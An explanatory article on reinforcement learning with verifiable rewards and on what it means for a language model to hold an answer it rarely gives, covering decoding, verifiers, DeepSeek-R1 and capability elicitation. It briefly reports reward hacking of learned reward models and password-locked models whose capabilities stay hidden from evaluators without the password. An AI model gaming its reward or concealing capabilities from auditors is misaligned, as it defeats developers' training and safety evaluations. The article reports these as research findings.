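# Reinforcement learning from sampled attempts with correctness rewards, and why a model can hold a correct answer without giving it reliably

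## How a language model produces an answer and how the answer is checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks every attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more probable. AI companies use the method mostly for mathematics and code, where it has raised scores a great deal. The training shows the model no worked solutions and can only reward answers the model has produced, which leaves some doubt about whether the model learns anything new or only becomes more reliable at what it could already do.

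### From prompt to answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives back a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words, digits, and punctuation marks. Numbers called *weights* determine the function's behaviour, and a model of ordinary size has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next.

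To write a response, software picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with each token as an action that extends the context by that token. Each choice therefore depends on the earlier ones, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

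Two common ways to pick a token are *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable one, and *sampling*, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most probable token more likely. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

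In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an example. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and their sum is 77. Suppose a model begins its response by listing the primes, and the first number it lists is 2 with a probability of 60%, 1 with a probability of 30% and 3 with a probability of 10% (these probabilities are invented). If it makes no further mistakes, starting with 2 gives the correct answer, 77. Starting with 1, which is not a prime, gives 78, and starting with 3 leaves out the 2 and gives 75. The same model can thus give three different answers to the same prompt, and its *success rate* on this problem, the probability that one attempt is correct, is 60%. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they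 become about 47%, 33% and 19%.

Greedy decoding would return 77 every time. If the probabilities were slightly different, with 50% for 1 and 40% for 2, it would return 78 every time, and a user who saw only that answer would conclude that the model cannot do the sum. Sampling at temperature 1 would still return 77 in four attempts out of ten.

A model's score depends on how its answers are drawn, and published scores mix these settings. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sampling at temperature 0.8 for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks on which each model had ten tries. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 in the first stage of training its reasoning model R1, then lowered the temperature to 0.7 in a later stage because higher values had made the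 text incoherent.

### Base models, chains of thought and rollouts

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The *base model* is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and usually it has only been pretrained. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model. Lambert and colleagues instead applied RLVR to models that had also learned from written examples and preference data. This difference matters when comparing results, because an ability those models had before reinforcement learning may have come from any of the earlier training stages.

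A *chain of thought* is the written reasoning that a model produces before its final answer. In the example of the primes, it is the list and the running total: 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 58 + 19 = 77. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the model only has to add 19 to 58 at the end, instead of getting from the question to 77 in one step. A prompt can be enough to make a model write a chain of thought, either with a few worked examples or with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". DeepSeek used a template that told R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It rewarded following this format and answering correctly with equal weight, and set no requirements for the content of the reasoning. During training, the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked earlier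 steps and tried alternatives more often.

One complete response, reasoning and final answer together, is a *rollout*, or simply an attempt. (Usage varies: in *DeepSeek-R1* a "rollout" is a whole batch of 8,192 responses.)

### Verifiers

A *verifier* is a program or judge that marks a rollout correct or incorrect. The standard verifier for mathematics checks the model's final answer against an answer key. The prompt specifies where the model should put that answer, often in a box in mathematical typesetting, and a short program extracts it and compares it with the stored answer, here 77. The standard verifier for code is a set of tests. In Lambert's example, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs it and checks that it returns 0 for an input of 0, 1 for 1, and 55 for 10. The verifier accepts any program that passes, however it is written.

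Both kinds check only the result, not the reasoning that led to it. The formal definition in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) splits a rollout into the reasoning and the final prediction, and the reward is 1 if the prediction equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise. A rollout that wrongly counts 1 as a prime, and then makes an addition error that lowers the sum by one, also arrives at 77 and earns the full reward.

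Verifiers also make errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models often failed to put the answer in the expected format. Lambert and colleagues found that a more forgiving extraction program, which looked for the answer in three ways, sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points with no change in the models' mathematics. With code, the usual error is accepting a wrong program because there are too few tests to catch its mistakes. The smaller of the two main Tülu 3 models solved 83.9% of the tasks on HumanEval at least once in ten tries, but only 79.2% on HumanEval+, which has the same kind of task and more tests. Gaps of five or ten points are as large as many of the improvements that papers attribute to training, so judging what a study's models learned requires knowing how it checked their answers.

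For the many tasks that have no answer key or tests, some researchers use a second language model as the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes recent work in which the judge assesses an open-ended response on each of several explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a single reward. This extends reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code, but the reward then depends heavily on how good the judge is.

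### The training loop and its alternatives

RLVR trains a model by repeating the same steps. Software samples several rollouts from the model for each problem in a batch, and the verifier gives every rollout a reward, typically 1 or 0. An update then changes the weights slightly to make the rewarded rollouts more probable, and the changed model produces the next batch of rollouts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts. The developers have to supply a stock of problems, each with something to check an answer against.

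The older way to teach a model to solve problems is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers supply complete written solutions, from people or from a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each token in them. When the solutions come from a stronger model, the training is called *distillation*. The solution to the prime-number question would teach the model the list, the order of the additions and the wording, even if the model would never have written such a text itself. A reward of 1 or 0 carries far less information than a full solution. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes the feedback in RLVR as weak but scalable and the feedback in fine-tuning as richer, and lists the question of when weak feedback is enough as unsolved.

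DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RLVR and no imitation stage because its researchers argued that human examples cap the performance of a model that learns to reproduce them. This was a hypothesis, and the final R1 did not follow it strictly. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of written examples to make its reasoning readable. The difference between the two methods affects what a rise in scores can mean, because in imitation the correct solutions come from outside the model, while in RLVR the model samples them itself. But the model producing those samples changes during training, and after thousands of updates it may differ noticeably from the base model.

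Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used earlier to make chatbots helpful and polite, has the same loop but a different source of reward. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their preferences, and its score replaces the verifier's mark. There is hardly another way to reward an explanation of opportunity cost, to take Lambert's example, because clarity and helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key. But a model in training can find responses that the reward model scores highly and that aren't good, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, after seeing that longer exposure led to reward hacking. When Lambert and colleagues added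 a reward model's scores to the verifier's marks, the results were noisier and accuracy on GSM8K was lower than with the marks alone.

### Where the method came from

Rewarding a model for correct answers is close to textbook reinforcement learning, and researchers had applied it to language models on a small scale since 2022. The version now in use took shape over about a year. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts on the same question. GRPO therefore doesn't need the separate model that PPO, the established algorithm, trains to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO raised the paper's 7-billion-weight model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. However, the rewards in that experiment came from a learned reward model,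 so it was not yet RLVR in the strict sense.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came from *Tülu 3* in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues took the RLHF procedure, replaced the reward model with a verification function, and trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. They first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but chose "verifiable" because it also covers tasks such as programming, which can have many correct solutions. The gains were modest, with the smaller model rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and the larger one staying at 93.5%.

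OpenAI had by then released a preview of o1. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful uses of this kind of training. DeepSeek made its methods public in January 2025, and the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. It reported that R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called RLVR "the dominant paradigm" for training reasoning models after pretraining.

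It is harder to tell whether the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came from new abilities or from more reliable use of existing ones. A model could average 15.6% by solving about one problem in six every time and the others never, or by solving every problem about one time in six. In the first case, training must have added solutions to problems the model could not solve before, while in the second it made the model do consistently what it could already do sometimes. DeepSeek's own researchers have leaned towards both explanations. Shao and colleagues thought that their training had promoted correct responses already among the model's likely outputs and had not improved its fundamental capabilities. Guo and colleagues set out to encourage new reasoning capabilities, but concluded that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which the right problems and a reliable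 verifier can unlock. In November 2026, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reported experiments with small models in an artificial world, where training established a new action if enough of the sampled attempts succeeded with it, and otherwise only strengthened existing behaviour.

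## What it means for a model to have an answer it does not give

Shao and colleagues' explanation of their results assumes that the model had the correct answers before the training began. Researchers mean at least four different things by such a claim:

1. In the sampling sense, the model sometimes gives the correct answer under the ordinary prompt.
2. In the prompting sense, it gives the answer under some reasonable prompt, though perhaps not the ordinary one.
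3. In the internal sense, its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) rank the correct answer above wrong ones, even if it hardly ever gives that answer.
4. In the component sense, it has every skill that the solution requires, even if it does not combine them.

A *latent ability* is one that a model has in some such sense but does not show in a typical response. *Elicitation* is any method that brings out a latent ability, such as a better prompt, repeated sampling or a little training.

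### The four senses in more detail

The model that answers 78 to the prime-number question under greedy decoding, but gives the correct answer, 77, in four out of ten sampled attempts, has the correct answer in the sampling sense. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they count a problem as within the model's potential if any of a set number of sampled responses is correct.

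The sampling sense separates ability from reliability, which an average score such as R1-Zero's 15.6% combines. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to falling scores, which may mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks at all, or that it still solves all of them but only on some attempts.

The prompting sense takes into account that a model's answers depend heavily on how a question is asked. A base model may continue a bare question with more questions, as on a worksheet, but answer it once the prompt includes a worked example. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the activations directly) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. To count as present, a capability must also survive small changes in wording.

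To test whether a model has an answer internally, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read information from the model's activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the probe scores the correct answer higher. A share of 100%, however the question is phrased, counts as perfect knowledge. The model does not have to produce the answer, because the researchers can supply it as a candidate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related view, that a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even an inactive one.

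Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates the component sense, which Qu calls primitive coverage, from the sampling sense. To measure primitive coverage, a researcher gives the model each step of a solution separately, with the intermediate results filled in, and takes the lowest success rate among the steps. For the prime-number question, the steps would be recognising primes and adding two numbers.

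### Which senses imply which

An answer that appears under the ordinary prompt also appears under some reasonable prompt, because the ordinary prompt is itself reasonable. This is the only implication among the four senses that always holds, and its reverse does not. For example, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so someone without the password could sample many times and see only weak answers.

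How often a model samples an answer can differ from how highly it ranks that answer internally. Gekhman and colleagues found that on 9% of their questions, a probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model that guesses will also sometimes give a correct answer that its activations do not rank above the wrong ones.

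A model that samples complete correct solutions should usually have the component skills, because those solutions consist of correct steps. But the steps may not be the ones the researcher had in mind, or the model may have memorised the answer. Qu also found models that occasionally completed a chain of operations correctly but almost always failed one of those operations when asked for it alone. The skill was available within the chain but not in isolation, so the test of components did not detect it.

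A model may be able to do each step of a problem and still rarely produce a full correct solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem where a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The example understates the difficulty, because a model may also fail to see which step comes next. Qu's models could perform two operations almost perfectly, but they never combined them correctly in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems.

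A model's ability to perform the component steps is not firmly linked to how it internally ranks answers either. A model could perform every addition in a long sum and still be unable to tell the right total from a wrong one when shown both. And a fact such as who wrote a certain book has hardly any component steps to test.

### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

The four senses concern single answers, but claims about models usually concern whole tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues give what they call informal definitions for these. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a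 prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

Possessing a capability therefore takes more than giving one correct answer. The model that returns 77 in four attempts out of ten has that answer in the sampling sense, but this does not show that it possesses the ability to add up primes. It possesses that ability only if some prompt makes it add them up well for other limits too.

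Under this definition, one successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but failed prompts do not rule it out, because a better prompt may exist. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from someone who does not know a prompt that brings it out. This matters most to developers and auditors who test models for dangerous capabilities, since a weak result may only mean that they used the wrong prompt.

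Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their definition excludes capabilities that no prompt would elicit but a little fine-tuning easily would. So if a model solves a kind of problem only after RLVR, and no reasonable prompt would have made it do so before, the base model did not have that capability under this definition, however short the training was.

### Ability as success when trying

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in terms of trying. On this analysis, a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapted this idea to machine learning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their account as the claim that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".

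Harding and Sharadin want an account of capability to meet three requirements. It should give weight to reliability, since a single success may be luck. It should separate competence from performance, since a pianist who sounds bad on an out-of-tune piano has not lost the ability to play. And it should exclude coincidental success, even when that success is reliable, since a student who has memorised the answer key can get every question right without being able to do the mathematics.

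The condition about trying is meant to exclude answers that are correct by coincidence. It does not require a language model to have intentions. A model counts as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The proposed test is whether the output changes when the question changes and stays the same when only the wording does. For example, a model might answer 77 when asked for the sum of the primes below 20. If it is really adding primes, it should still answer 77 when asked to "add up the primes under 20", but 129 when the limit is 30. A model instructed "Whatever I ask, answer 77" would answer the original question correctly, but it would give the same answer for a limit of 30, so its success is no evidence of ability.

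A model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a temperature, under which it reliably succeeds when it attempts the task. To test for this, a researcher samples responses under several sets of conditions, discards those that are not attempts at the task, and counts successes among the rest. The discarded responses include refusals and cases where a base model adds more questions to a worksheet instead of answering.

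Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input also changes the task. If a model tries only on a narrow range of inputs, its success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on others. Several explanations of an output may also fit the model's behaviour, and researchers may then have to examine its internal workings.

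This account is close to Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession, but adds a safeguard against coincidence. Both are stricter than the sampling sense. A model that succeeds on three of 1,000 serious attempts at a type of problem does not succeed reliably, so it lacks the ability under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, but they accept that if very little fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

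### Hard cases

A program that picks every token at random, with equal probability, will type out a correct proof of any theorem that has one if it runs for long enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token proof is one in 10^500 on each attempt. In the sampling sense, with no limit on attempts, this program has every possible proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and answer that base models succeed within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Harding and Sharadin's account instead excludes the program because its output would be the same if it were given a different theorem.

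A limit on attempts does not separate ability from guessing on yes/no questions. A program that tosses a coin is right about half the time, so it soon gives the correct answer to any of them. Researchers have to check whether the model's answers depend on the content of the questions, for example by rephrasing each question so that the correct answer changes from yes to no. They can also read the model's reasoning, if it writes any.

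The prompt with the dictionary is an easy case for the reasonableness test, but many prompts fall between a dictionary and a plain instruction. A prompt that lists the primes below 20 leaves the model only the addition to do. If the model then answers 77, this shows that it can add, but not whether it can find primes. Qu proposes measuring the effect of this kind of help by giving the model the first few steps of a verified solution and recording how often it completes the rest. If the model succeeds much more often than it does unaided, it may be having trouble combining the steps. This result supports a claim in the component sense, but it does not show that the model has the whole capability, because the prompt provided part of it.

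The hardest case is a skill that appears only after long training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that training can improve the scores in both cases. They propose *excess description length* as a measure of how much information about the task the model absorbs from the training data. To calculate it, one records, before the model trains on each example, how many bits it would take to encode the correct label using the model's predictions. This number is smaller when the model gives the label a higher probability. One then adds up these bits over the dataset and subtracts the number it would take to encode the labels of the same number of new examples using the finished model.

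Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models learn from 1,000 yes/no labels. Both start out guessing, at 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits per label. The first reaches its final level after 20 examples, so its total is 20 bits for those plus 98 for the remaining 980, or 118. Subtracting the 100 bits that the finished model would need for all 1,000 labels leaves an excess of 18. The second needs 600 examples, for a total of 600 + 40 = 640 bits and an excess of 540. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first model's small excess suggests elicitation, while the second's large excess suggests teaching.

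This measure gives a rough way to judge whether the model already had the skill that appears after long training. The more information the training had to supply, the weaker the claim that it did. But Donoway and colleagues define the measure for training on labelled examples, and in RLVR the model learns from its own rollouts, so the measure does not carry over directly.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

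Ordinary language models share the main feature of random typing. Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives a nonzero probability to a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its context. Wu and colleagues still think RLVR is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2. If a nonzero probability were enough to count as having an answer, every model would already have every answer, and training could not add any.

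Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible to a model only if its success rate is above a stated threshold. In practice, they draw a fixed number of responses and check whether at least one is correct. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the similar idea of *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets. They describe behaviours as lying in basins if ordinary sampling produces them regularly, in tails if they are rare but turn up with more sampling, and behind barriers if the model would have to get through a series of improbable intermediate steps to reach them. They define elicitation as training that makes accessible behaviours more frequent, and creation as training that brings new behaviours within reach.

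Whether a model counts as having an answer can depend on how many attempts it is given. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%. This figure comes from the rule of thumb that after no successes in n attempts, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with n set to 128. They call a problem feasible if the success rate is at least 12.5%, or one in eight, and treat rates in between as transitional. The five-step problem, with a success rate of 0.24%, falls well below the lower threshold. A model would have about a 73% chance of never solving it in 128 attempts, but the same model would have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

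A claim that a model has an answer in the sampling sense should therefore state the number of attempts, the prompt, the temperature and the verifier. The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 rollouts per question. An answer that appears once in five attempts would nearly always turn up among them, while one that appears once in 100,000 attempts would almost never do so, even though a researcher with enough computing power could find it. Both answers are present in the base model, but the training would almost never reward the rare one directly.

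### The argument that training only elicits

With these distinctions, the case for seeing RLVR as elicitation can be set out step by step. Yue and colleagues make the argument in roughly this form:

1. The base model produces correct rollouts on the problems in question within a feasible number of attempts.
2. These rollouts are not correct by luck.
3. So the base model already has the ability to solve the problems.
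4. Rewarding correct rollouts raises their probability.
5. So the gain from training is elicitation, not the creation of a new ability.

The main objection to the first premise is that it may hold for most problems but not all. Wu and colleagues report some questions that only the trained model solved at the budgets they used, but more that only the base model solved.

The second premise is open to doubt when the verifier checks only the final answer, because wrong reasoning can lead to the right number. For this reason, Yue and colleagues read some of the chains of thought. They also consider coding problems a safer check, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

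Whether the third follows from these premises depends on what "ability" means. It does in the sampling sense, but Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, and a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts does not succeed reliably.

Few dispute that reward raises the probability of correct rollouts, but training may do more than that. In the example from Wang and colleagues, practice on single steps raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%. The success rate on the five-step problem then rises from 0.24% to about 17%, even if the model was never rewarded for solving a five-step problem.

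The conclusion covers only problems for which all the premises hold, and even then it depends on the number of attempts allowed. Wang and colleagues call the rise from 0.24% to 17% a new capability because the problem moves from below their lower threshold to above their upper one. Someone who allows the base model 1,024 attempts could accept the same success rates and call the rise elicitation. They would disagree with Wang and colleagues only about how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it.

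## Why a model misses answers it can produce

A model that gives the correct answer, 77, to the prime-number question in four attempts out of ten can produce the answer when sampled, but it still gets the other six wrong. This happens partly because of what the model learned from its training text and partly because of how software turns its probabilities into a response.

### Imitating good and bad solutions

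During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, whether or not the text is correct. Suppose the prime-number question appears many times in the training text, and 60% of the solutions there begin the list of primes with 2, 30% with 1 and 10% with 3. A model that predicts this text as well as possible gives the three openings those same probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it begins the list incorrectly in 40% of attempts. Pretraining favours the correct solution only to the extent that it appears more often in the text.

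*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every writer is equally likely to answer any given question, the best predictor gives each answer as often as the writers do on average, so its expected score is the average of their scores. A model that learns from three people who solve 90%, 60% and 30% of problems would therefore solve 60%. At a low temperature, the model can score above this average. If the writers make different mistakes, the correct answer is often the most common one, and a low temperature makes the model choose the most common answer more often, much like a vote among the writers.

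Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that learned chess only from records of games. Two of the models, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300, played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players, probably because its training games were less varied. The proof also simplifies real text, where a careful textbook looks different from a hasty forum post, so a model may do better than average when the prompt resembles the textbook.

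Models also imitate human mistakes when they write code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code in places where programmers had often made errors. The models wrote about as many buggy completions as correct ones (149 and 151 on average), and 44% of the bugs were identical to ones people had made there.

### Small errors over many steps

A long solution can fail even if every step is likely to succeed. If each of 50 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This rises to about 61% at 99% per step and about 95% at 99.9%.

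Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length of task a model can finish. A model with a success rate of p per step completes at least half of its attempts at tasks of up to about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrected half of its errors in time, its effective accuracy per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and its success rate over 50 steps from 36% to 61%.

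The error rate also rises over the course of a long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number assigned to it. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns that the models could see. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when that record contained no errors, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors.

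Models that write a long chain of thought before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. In September 2025, a version of GPT-5 had the best result, at over 2,100 steps, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 432.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, describes independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests instead that runs either go well or go badly off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

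### When the most likely answer is still a minority

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. The correct answer is eight times as likely as any other, but a single attempt will still be wrong 60% of the time. Taking the most common answer from many attempts will almost always give the correct one.

This spread is a natural result of learning to predict text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and recorded the share of the largest group. In base models that answered in a word or a sentence, this share roughly matched accuracy. When the most common answer made up 70% of the samples, for example, it was correct about 70% of the time. Their explanation is that if such answers were right only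 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by making them less probable, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements.

In a base model whose answer shares match its accuracy, a leading answer with a 40% share would be correct on about 40% of such questions. This match broke down when the models wrote a chain of thought or had gone through instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, so the share is a weaker guide to correctness for most mathematics problems.

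### Greedy choices and two kinds of sharpening

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can also miss the most probable response. Suppose a model can open its solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.6 and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Opening B has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation, so its response has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding takes A, the more probable opening, and ends up with a response of probability 0.30.

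*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if that response has a probability above one half. A product of probabilities cannot be larger than any of its factors, so each token in the response must also have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding will choose it. When the most probable response has a probability below one half, greedy decoding can miss it, as it does here.

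*Sharpening* means moving probability toward responses the model already produces, without adding new ones. Lowering the temperature does this token by token. At a temperature of 0.5, software squares the probabilities of the two openings, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling B falls from 40% to 31%. Sharpening whole responses means squaring the probabilities of the three complete responses instead. This gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, and B rises to 47%. A higher exponent drives the two methods further apart:

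| Exponent | Probability of B, sharpening each token | Probability of B, sharpening whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (temperature 0.5) | 31% | 47% |
| 4 (temperature 0.25) | 16% | 61% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sampling at a low temperature is equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole responses. A low temperature favours openings with many mediocre continuations, while sharpening whole responses favours openings that lead to a few very probable ones. In a follow-up with the same main title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that the two methods can favour almost entirely different responses, even when a response is only two tokens long. They also tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. It scored 35.9% with ordinary sampling, 62.3% at a low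 temperature and 71.9% with power sampling, which sharpens whole responses without any training, so the low temperature alone produced most of the gain.

The most probable response need not contain the most probable answer. Suppose both continuations of A end in 77, the correct answer, and B ends in 78. Then 77 has a total probability of 60%, even though B is the most probable single response. Greedy decoding does not find B, but it still gives the correct answer.

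Sharpening also helps only if probable responses tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues found that on MATH, one small model's correct responses were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. But their comparison pools different problems, and an easy problem may make a response both more probable and more often correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, separated the two effects across eight ways of choosing tokens and six benchmarks. No method reliably beat a low temperature on all benchmarks. More probable responses were often more likely to be correct when compared across questions, but among responses to the same question, the average correlation was about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. MATH500 is therefore a favourable case for sharpening. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zhou and colleagues' method raised the same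 Qwen model's score only from 29.4% to 30.2%.

### Producing an answer and judging one

A model may recognise 77 as correct and still write 78. One reason is that checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Factoring 8,633 by hand may take many trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that it equals 89 × 97. Huang and colleagues similarly note that computing the probability of a given response from a language model is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable. A judgement also requires only a yes or a no, while a written answer requires many suitable tokens in a row.

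Imperfect judging can still be useful. Suppose a model writes the correct answer in 30% of attempts and, when judging answers, accepts 80% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 24 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are correct.

Factual questions provide good recent evidence for such a gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether statements of these facts were true before they could produce the facts. Later training on unrelated facts harmed their ability to produce the facts more than their ability to judge them.

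Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games. For games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost no scores, so these figures are not directly comparable. A fairer test is to have the model judge a dispute between two people, one of whom has the right score. GPT-5.4 would accept only the right score in about 70% of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

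The gap closed for facts that the training text covered well, such as recent closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, because the models became accurate at both tasks. It never fully closed for winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. More reasoning effort did not close it. Accepting a correct answer can also be weak evidence that a model knows it. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers.

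*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small model that learned to tell whether a route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, but could not generate a single correct route. The model had special training in judging routes, so the result shows that such a wide gap between judging and generating is possible, but not that ordinary models have one.

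The evidence on mathematical reasoning is less favourable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models with RLVR to solve mathematics problems, then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.0%. The middle one fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, and the largest rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. When the models were instead rewarded for correctly judging their own solutions, the smallest model's accuracy as a judge reached 62.3%. These models also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The largest averaged 38.4% over six benchmarks after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve.

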